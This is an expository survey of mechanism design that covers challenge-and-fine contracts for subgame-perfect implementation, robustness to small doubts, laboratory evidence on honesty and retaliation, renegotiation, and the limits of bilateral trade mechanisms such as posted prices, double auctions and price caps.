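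The offer at 6 tests whether the buyer lied. He has already paid the fine, so he only compares buying at 6 with a 50% chance of getting the good for free. If the good is worth 14 to him, buying gives him 8 and the 50% chance gives him 7 on average, so he buys. If it is worth 10, buying gives him 4 and the 50% chance gives him 5 on average, so he refuses.

The seller can predict this. She gets 15 instead of 10 by challenging a lie, and −4 instead of 10 by challenging the truth, so she challenges only lies. The buyer therefore loses 1 by saying "low" when the good is worth 14, and 4 by saying "high" when it is worth 10. In the only subgame-perfect outcome, the buyer tells the truth, the seller doesn't challenge, and nobody pays a fine.

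No simultaneous mechanism can implement this price rule, because the rule is not monotonic. When the value rises from 10 to 14, a sale at 10 does not fall in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule would keep the price at 10. Moore and Repullo give a similar example, in which a town builds a bridge and charges people more if they value it more. If the bridge was already worth building and one household's willingness to pay rises from 1 to 100, a monotonic rule cannot raise that household's contribution.

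The same idea works whenever the designer can find two options that a liar and an honest person would rank differently. If both parties have something to reveal, they go through the stages twice, swapping roles the second time. Moore and Repullo prove that three stages are enough to implement almost any rule when there is a divisible good, such as money, that everyone wants. With only two agents, the designer must also be able to waste enough of the good.

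### Where a small doubt breaks the argument

The reasoning above requires the seller to be certain of the value. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues instead give each party a private signal that is almost always right. If the buyer's signal is much more reliable than the seller's, the buyer's is probably correct when the two disagree.

Honesty is then no longer an equilibrium. Suppose both signals are high and the buyer says "low". If the seller expects him to be honest, she will conclude that his signal was low and that her own was a mistake. She now thinks the good is probably worth 10, so she does not challenge, and the buyer gains 4 by lying. His announcement could not change her mind when she was certain of the value, but now she treats it as evidence, and gives it more weight the more she trusts him.

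This failure is less serious than it sounds, because a nearly honest equilibrium remains. In it, a seller with a high signal challenges "low" four times in five. A lie then gains the buyer 4 a fifth of the time and costs him 1 the rest of the time, so he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If both values are equally likely and the seller's signal is wrong 1% of the time, the buyer lies in fewer than 3% of the cases where his signal is high, and the price is nearly always right.

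A different pattern of errors creates a much worse equilibrium. Suppose that when the signals disagree, the low one is probably right. In this equilibrium, the buyer always says "low", the seller never challenges, and the price is 10 even when both signals are high. If she did challenge, he would infer that she had seen a low signal, decide that his own signal was wrong, and refuse the test offer. She expects this, so she does not challenge. If he were certain that the good was worth 14, a challenge could not make him doubt it, and his threat to refuse would not be credible.

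The buyer's belief is consistent with the theory because challenges never happen in this equilibrium, so he can attribute an unexpected one to a mistake by a seller with a low signal. The belief still seems far-fetched, since a seller with a high signal has more to gain from a challenge.

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if a mechanism with finitely many strategies implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, some arbitrarily small doubts give it an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. By Maskin's argument, the mechanism must have a Nash equilibrium with a wrong outcome in some state. The stages exclude this equilibrium only because it relies on a threat that isn't credible, and the right kind of doubt can make the threat credible. Chung and Ely prove a similar result for undominated strategies. A designer who wants protection against every small doubt therefore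 gains nothing from stages for most purposes, since she can implement monotonic rules without them.

She may not need that much protection. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that each player typically knows his own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only players' doubts about each other's preferences. This restriction removes the bad equilibrium above. A buyer who knew that the good was worth 14 to him would buy it at 6 whatever the challenge suggested, so the seller would challenge. Like Chung and Ely's result, this argument is weaker when the good's value depends on hidden defects instead of the buyer's taste.

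### Buyers who expect a challenge for telling the truth

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a contract of this kind on 348 students in Melbourne. The good was worth 70 or 20, and the price was half the value the buyer announced. If the seller challenged a "low" announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the good at 25. If he refused, the seller also paid 25 and the good was destroyed. Unlike in the example with 14 and 10, the seller could also challenge "high". The buyer then paid the fine and was offered the good at 75, which was more than it could be worth. Each subject played ten rounds with exact information about the good's value and ten with noisy signals, against changing partners.

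With exact information, the later stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93% of lies and 4% of truthful "high" announcements, and buyers who had lied accepted the test offer more than 90% of the time. At these rates, a buyer with the valuable good could expect to earn about 33 by telling the truth and 23 by lying. Yet buyers lied in 31% of cases, and still lied in about a quarter of cases in the last four rounds.

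To find out why, the experimenters ran extra sessions with 90 subjects, in which they paid buyers for accurate predictions.

| | Buyers' average estimate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller challenges a truthful "high" | 30% | 9% |
| Seller challenges a lie | 59% | 85% |

Someone who believed the average estimates would expect to earn about 17 by telling the truth and 37 by lying. In 73% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their own estimates implied that lying would pay better. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore came from the subjects' own inclination to be honest rather than from the contract's incentives. This is encouraging for the two-round mechanisms of Kartik and colleagues, which need one party to have a slight preference for honesty. Buyers who kept lying never saw what happened after an honest "high", so they had no chance to correct their beliefs.

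When the experimenters stopped sellers from challenging "high", lying with exact information fell to 7% among subjects who had already played the noisy version. The contract with 14 and 10 already rules out such challenges. But contracts this simple work only in limited cases, such as when only one party's preferences are in doubt.

Noise made lying more common. Buyers with a high signal lied in 46% of cases when signals were wrong 5% of the time, and in 52% when they were wrong 10% of the time. With 1% errors, they lied about as often as with 5%. But sellers challenged between 85% and 89% of lies, so lying remained unprofitable, and play stayed far from the bad equilibrium in which nobody challenges.

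Noise also led sellers to challenge honest buyers. A buyer with a low signal who faced a challenge might infer that the seller's signal was high. Both signals were equally reliable in this experiment, so the good would then be worth 45 on average, and he should buy it at 25. This gave sellers a reason to challenge a report of "low" even when their own signal was low. They did so about 20% of the time, compared with 5% under exact information, and buyers accepted nearly 30% of these challenges, compared with 2%.

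### Retaliation

A challenge costs the buyer money, and he may want to retaliate whether or not he lied. In the contract with 14 and 10, a buyer caught lying loses only 1 by refusing the test offer, while the seller loses 17, so he gives up about 6 cents for each dollar she loses.

In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found in experiments that large fines provoke retaliation against legitimate challenges. Using data from an earlier version of that study, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues report that subjects would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of a challenger's money. Most would probably retaliate if destroying a dollar cost them 6 cents. A seller who expects retaliation has little reason to challenge, and a buyer who knows that can lie safely.

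Changing the test price does not help much. The test works only if the price is between 5 and 7, and even at a price just above 5, retaliation costs the buyer less than 13 cents per dollar. A buyer never loses more by refusing than the gap between the two values, and here that gap is small. The experimenters used values of 70 and 20, which let them set the cost at 60 cents per dollar to keep retaliation out of their results. Their high acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of how buyers would behave under contracts where the values are closer.

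Fehr and colleagues extended the theory to include people who return unkindness, and used it to design another mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, deal with the problem of doubt by having the parties report simultaneously. The seller commits herself before she hears the buyer's announcement, so a lie cannot mislead her about the value. Their two-stage *simultaneous report mechanism* can fully implement any social choice function. The result assumes that players initially expect each other to be rational, but not that they still do after a surprising move.

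In laboratory experiments, the mechanism did well at inducing honesty, whether subjects had exact or noisy information, and it outperformed several earlier designs. It also led to efficient investment in a hold-up problem where both sides could invest, and subjects were willing to use it when they had a choice. Chen, Holden and colleagues prove that the mechanism withstands small doubts about the state. It presumably does not withstand every kind of doubt, because the theorem of Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues covers every finite mechanism for a non-monotonic rule.

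### When the parties can tear up the contract

These contracts rely on the threat of wasteful punishments for both parties, such as destroying the good or paying fines to an outsider. When a punishment is due, both parties would do better to cancel it and share the savings. If they expect to do that, the punishment no longer deters them. Maskin and Moore analysed this problem of *renegotiation* in 1999. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, it can make implementation much harder when there are only two agents.

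For example, suppose the good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and that whenever the contract prescribes waste, the two agree to trade instead and split the gain equally. Every outcome then divides the full value of the good between them, so whatever one loses, the other gains.

If a contract gives the seller 14 when the good is worth 14, her equilibrium strategy must secure her 14 whatever the buyer does, since he would gain from any move that gave her less. If she uses the same strategy when the good is worth 10, there are two possible outcomes. If the contract prescribes trade, she gets the same price as before. If it prescribes no trade, they renegotiate and split the gain equally, so her share is 5 instead of 7. She loses at most 2 either way, so she gets at least 12. Therefore no contract, however many stages it has, can make the price 14 when the good is worth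 14 and 10 when it is worth 10.

Under the same assumptions, the parties need no contract to get a price of half the value, because haggling on delivery produces it. The experiment with 70 and 20 used this price rule.

Delay may be a better threat than fines or destruction, because the parties cannot recover lost time by agreeing to ignore the contract. Rubinstein and Wolinsky's *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* adds time to the problem of a buyer and a seller whose valuations a court cannot verify.

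With three agents, the designer can punish two of them at once by paying the third. This wastes nothing, so the group as a whole cannot gain by renegotiating. Maskin and Sjöström, citing a 1999 paper by Sjöström, report that the general positive results seem to still hold when agents can renegotiate, provided there are at least three agents and a good such as money.

The outsider who collects the fines could serve as the third agent if the buyer and the seller cannot cancel the fines without her consent. But she then has a stake in the outcome. In the original contract, a false challenge when the good is worth 10 lowers the seller's payoff from 10 to −4, while the outsider collects 18. The seller and the outsider could together gain 4 by arranging the challenge and sharing the fines, at the expense of a truthful buyer.

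## Bargaining when each side's valuation is private

Contracts with challenges and fines work only if the buyer and the seller both know what the good is worth to each of them. Often they don't. The owner of a used car knows the lowest price she would accept, s, and a buyer knows the most he would pay, b, but neither wants to tell the other. A sale at price p gives her p − s and him b − p, so together they gain b − s at any price, and they should trade whenever b is greater than s. In most cases, no bargaining protocol can ensure that they do unless an outsider puts in money.

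### Why some good trades must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this under the following assumptions:

- Each trader knows their own value. The other trader knows only its distribution, which has positive density throughout some interval. The two values are independent.
- The intervals overlap, so neither trader can be sure in advance that the seller's value is below the buyer's.
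- Both traders are risk-neutral, and money enters their payoffs additively.
- After learning their own value, either trader may refuse to take part, and does so if they expect to lose.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The theorem uses *Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each trader's strategy is a best reply at every value they might have, given the other's strategy and the distribution of the other's value. Under the assumptions above, no protocol has a Bayesian equilibrium in which the traders trade exactly when b is greater than s.

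The reason is easiest to see when each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with value 0.80 can always behave as if his value were 0.79. He would then get the car as often as a buyer with value 0.79, for the same payments, and each time it would be worth 0.01 more to him. His expected gain must therefore exceed that buyer's by at least 0.01 times that buyer's probability of getting the car. Adding up such steps from 0 to b gives the minimum expected gain of a buyer with value b.

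If trade is fully efficient, a buyer with value t gets the car whenever s is below t, which has probability t. The steps then add up to a gain of b²/2 for a buyer with value b, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must gain 1/6 on average. But the gain from trade, b − s when b is larger and 0 otherwise, averages only 1/6. The two sides together must gain 1/3, so an outsider must supply the missing 1/6. A Groves mechanism costs the outsider exactly this much on average, because when the two trade, the buyer pays s, the seller receives b, and the outsider pays the difference.

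Several of the assumptions are essential. A mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet would make efficient trade possible without a subsidy if the traders had to commit before learning their values, although some traders would later expect to lose. The result also depends on values having positive density throughout an interval. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then produces every efficient trade and no others. But if every value in between has a tiny positive density, full efficiency is again impossible. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that money enters payoffs additively, and find that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility functions do not respond too strongly to their private information.

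### How much the traders lose

Since full efficiency is out of reach, the traders might trade only when b exceeds s by at least some margin c. With uniform values, the average gain from trade is then (1 − c)²(1 + 2c)/6. A buyer with value t gets the car with probability t − c if t is at least c, and never otherwise, so the same steps as before show that buyers and sellers together must receive at least (1 − c)³/3. The gain covers this amount only if c is at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that, with uniform values, a margin of 1/4 gives the highest average gain that any protocol can achieve in equilibrium.

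The simplest alternative is a *posted price*, which is set in advance and takes effect if both traders agree to it. At a price of p, they trade with probability p(1 − p) and together gain 1/2 on average when they do. The best price is therefore 1/2.

| Rule | When they trade | Probability of trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency | b > s | 50% | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Best equilibrium of any protocol | b ≥ s + 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
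| Posted price of 1/2 | s ≤ 1/2 ≤ b | 25% | 1/8 = 0.125 |

Private information thus costs the traders at least 16% of the possible gain. A posted price loses 25%.

### Why dominant strategies leave only posted prices

Under a posted price, each trader's dominant strategy is to accept if the price is good for them. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that give both traders a dominant strategy, if neither trader may lose by taking part and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

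When the mechanism does not use lotteries, the argument has four steps:

1. *The traders' own reports cannot affect the price.* If two reports by the buyer led to a sale at different prices, he would always make the cheaper one. So the price can depend only on the seller's report. By the same argument for the seller, it can depend only on the buyer's.
2. *If a seller with value s sells to some buyer, any seller with a lower value sells to him too.* She could otherwise claim to have value s and gain.
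3. *All sales have the same price.* Suppose sales occur at the pairs of values (s₁, b₁) and (s₂, b₂), where s₁ is no higher than s₂. By step 2, a sale also occurs at (s₁, b₂). This pair has the same seller as (s₁, b₁) and the same buyer as (s₂, b₂), so by step 1 all three sales have the same price, p.
4. *Everyone who would gain at p trades.* A seller with a value below p could copy the report of a seller who sells, and a buyer with a value above p could copy the report of a buyer who buys.

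With lotteries, let q(s, b) be the probability of trade. Each trader's expected gain is again a sum of small steps, this time for each value of the other trader separately. Since no money enters or leaves, the two gains must add up to the total:

(b − s)·q(s, b) = ∫ q(s, t) dt + ∫ q(t, b) dt, with both integrals running from s to b.

If q is smooth, differentiating with respect to b and then s gives (b − s)·∂²q/∂s∂b = 0. So q is a function of b plus a function of s. It must also be zero when s = b, so q(s, b) = G(b) − G(s) for some increasing function G. This is the probability that a price drawn from the distribution G falls between s and b.

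A mechanism may look more flexible than a posted price when it isn't. Suppose the traders report their values and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the midpoint with a probability equal to the difference between the reports. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but the mechanism is equivalent to drawing a price at random between 0 and 1. With uniform values, the average gain is only 1/12. A lottery over prices can't have a higher average gain than the best price in it.

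Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, prove that the result also holds when a buyer and a seller bargain over many goods, as long as the mechanism does not use lotteries.

### The double auction and its other equilibria

A simple protocol, the *double auction*, can achieve an expected gain of 9/64 instead of 1/8. The seller names an asking price and the buyer names a bid at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium for uniform values in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b bids 2b/3 + 1/12. The bid reaches the asking price exactly when b is at least s + 1/4, so this equilibrium achieves the maximum expected gain. A seller with value 0.3 asks for 0.45 and a buyer with value 0.5 bids about 0.42, so they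 don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

But this is only partial implementation, because it is also an equilibrium for every seller to ask for 1 and every buyer to bid 0. Nobody trades, and neither side can bring about a trade except at a price that gives them no gain. Assuming that people avoid weakly dominated strategies does not rule this equilibrium out, because asking for 1 is the seller's best reply to a bid of 1, and bidding 0 is the buyer's best reply to an asking price of 0.

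Between these extremes, there is an equilibrium for every price p between 0 and 1. Sellers with values up to p ask for p and the rest ask for 1, while buyers with values of at least p bid p and the rest bid 0. The result is the same as with a posted price of p, so the average gain ranges from almost 0 to 1/8, depending on p. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for uniform values, one with smooth strategies and one with step strategies like these.

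The posted price also has a bad equilibrium, like the one in which all three voters vote for y. If the traders answer simultaneously, both may refuse, whatever their values, since neither can bring about a trade alone. But refusing a price that would benefit you is weakly dominated, so the posted price fully implements its rule if people avoid dominated strategies. Asking the buyer only after the seller has agreed also removes the problem, because the buyer then gives up a gain if he refuses a good price.

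The choice therefore depends on how much the designer trusts the traders to find the good equilibrium of the double auction. If they play that equilibrium with probability π and otherwise do not trade, the double auction beats a posted price of 1/2 only when π exceeds 8/9, which seems a lot to expect of two strangers who meet once.

### What a designer can guarantee

*Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade* (Yamashita, 2014) studies a designer who estimates how the values are distributed but knows nothing about what the traders believe. She assumes only that they avoid weakly dominated strategies. A mechanism's *guarantee* is the average, under her estimate, of the worst outcome that such strategies could produce for each pair of values. With uniform values, the double auction guarantees nothing, while a posted price of 1/2 guarantees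 1/8.

Yamashita proves that no finite mechanism has a higher guarantee than the best posted price if (b − s) times the density of the pair (s, b) rises with b and falls with s whenever b > s. Uniform values satisfy this condition, as does any distribution in which high-value buyers and low-value sellers are at least as likely as others. The condition can fail if high-value buyers are rare.

The proof starts with a buyer who stays out. A buyer with a slightly higher value can copy that buyer, or use an undominated message that gives him at least as much whatever the seller does. Repeating this for higher and higher values gives each buyer an undominated message and a minimum gain. The same construction works for sellers. If everyone uses these messages, the probabilities of trade satisfy the equation from Hagerty and Rogerson's setting, except that the left-hand side may now exceed the right.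 Because traders may play this way, the designer cannot guarantee more than the largest average gain that this inequality permits.

The best posted price reaches this limit because, under Yamashita's condition, adding other trades loses more than it gains. Suppose the designer tries to make trade certain between a seller with value 0.2 and a buyer with value 0.4. The price must be below 0.4, so a buyer with value 0.55 may hold out for that price, and some trades that would have occurred at a price of 1/2 fail.

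Two other approaches also allow for traders who may not play the equilibrium the designer intends. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, assumes that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-1 trader responds to a naive guess about the other trader, a level-2 trader responds to a level-1 trader, and so on. If the designer cannot observe the traders' levels, only random posted prices give traders of every level a reason to be honest. Brooks and Du, in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, judge a mechanism by its worst performance across all equilibria and any information the traders might have, and apply this test to bilateral trade.

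### Letting the seller lower the price

A mechanism can have the same guarantee as a posted price and still be better. *Robustly Ranking Mechanisms* (Börgers and Smith, 2012) compares mechanisms by eliminating weakly dominated strategies, assuming only that the traders rule nothing out. It ranks some trading mechanisms above those with dominant strategies.

*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2019) takes one example from that work, the *price cap*. The designer sets a maximum price. The seller may refuse to trade, accept this price or name a lower one, and the buyer then accepts or refuses. If both would have agreed to the cap as a posted price, they still trade, since the buyer also accepts anything lower. If the buyer's value is below the cap, the seller may lower the price enough for him to accept. Neither trader can lose, because the seller never chooses a price below her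 value and the buyer can refuse any price above his.

This does not contradict Yamashita's theorem. In the worst case, the seller never lowers the price, so a cap of 1/2 guarantees 1/8, the same as a posted price of 1/2. How much better it does depends on what she knows:

| What the seller knows about b | Average gain with a cap of 1/2 |
|---|---|
| Only that it is uniform | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Whether it is above or below 1/2 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
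| Its exact value | 7/48 ≈ 0.146 |

In the first case, the seller never uses her freedom, because without a cap she would ask (1 + s)/2, which is at least 1/2. In the last case, the average gain is higher than in the best equilibrium above, where each trader knows nothing about the other's value except its distribution.

A designer with some knowledge of the traders' beliefs can do better still. If she is sure that the seller knows b exactly, she should remove the cap. The seller then asks for b whenever b is above s, and the traders realise the full gain of 1/6, all of which goes to the seller. But if the designer is wrong, the seller may ask for too much, so no gain is guaranteed without a cap.

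Börgers and Li call a mechanism *strategically simple* if each trader can choose well by considering only the other's possible preferences and assuming that the other avoids dominated strategies. The price cap is strategically simple because the seller needs to think only about how much the buyer might pay. The double auction is not, because the seller's best asking price depends on the buyer's bid, which depends on what he thinks she will ask for, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. Börgers and Li prove that the strategically simple mechanisms for this problem are those in which one trader proposes terms and the other accepts or refuses.

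Börgers, Li and Wang (2025), in *Undominated mechanisms*, propose a general test under which a designer should reject a mechanism if another does at least as well in every scenario she considers plausible and better in at least one. The posted price of 1/2 fails this test against a cap of 1/2 if she thinks the seller might know something about the buyer. The test seems a better guide than the guarantee alone, which is the same for both mechanisms.

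### Mechanisms that waste some of the payment

The designer could also let the buyer pay more than the seller receives, with the difference going to an outsider or being lost. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives a short proof that this never helps if the mechanism does not use lotteries. Consider the most eager pair, a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 1, and suppose he pays y and she receives x ≤ y. No buyer with a value below y ever trades, since he would face a price of at least y with any seller. Similarly, no seller with a value above x ever trades. Any posted price between x and y therefore produces every trade that the mechanism does.

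Wasting money can increase the gains from trade if the mechanism also uses lotteries. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a mechanism that does both and yields larger gains than any posted price. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, explain how wasting money helps and how much it can help.

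Suppose the seller's value is 0 or 0.55 and the buyer's is 0.45 or 1. No single price suits both the pair (0, 0.45) and the pair (0.55, 1), so under any lottery over posted prices, their probabilities of trade add up to at most 1. The following mechanism gives each of them a probability of 10/11:

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Probability of trade | Buyer pays if they trade | Seller receives |
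|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 10/11 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 10/11 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | – | – |

Honesty is a dominant strategy. A seller with value 0 who faces a buyer with value 1 gets 0.50 by telling the truth. If she claimed 0.55, she would get 0.55 with probability 10/11, which is also worth 0.50. Without the lottery, both pairs would have to trade for certain. This seller could then insist on receiving 0.55 and this buyer on paying 0.45, so an outsider would have to cover the difference of 0.10.

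In this small example, the traders keep none of the gain from the two pairs that trade with probability 10/11. With a longer sequence of possible values, they can keep more than half the gain at many pairs that could not all trade at any single price. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, this makes each trader's expected gain larger than under any posted price by an arbitrarily large factor. In these distributions, sellers tend to have high values and buyers low ones.

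With uniform values, however, wasting money does not help. The trade probabilities in such a mechanism satisfy the same inequality as in Yamashita's proof, so when his condition holds, the mechanism cannot produce a larger gain than the best posted price. There is also a practical difficulty, as with fines in contracts, because a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 0.45 would both rather trade privately than let the whole payment go to waste.

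Dominant-strategy mechanisms cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the full gain from trade for every distribution, even if they are allowed to waste money. But Babaioff and colleagues cite a 2026 result that, when the values are independent, the best Bayesian equilibrium mechanism always achieves at least half of the full gain, and that no higher fraction holds for all distributions.

Posted prices look better if the designer counts the good's total value to whoever ends up with it, including a seller who keeps it. The best posted price then achieves at least about 74% of the maximum when values are independent, and 94% when they are also uniform. But this measure includes value that the seller had before any bargaining, so the gain from trade is more useful to traders deciding whether to use a protocol.
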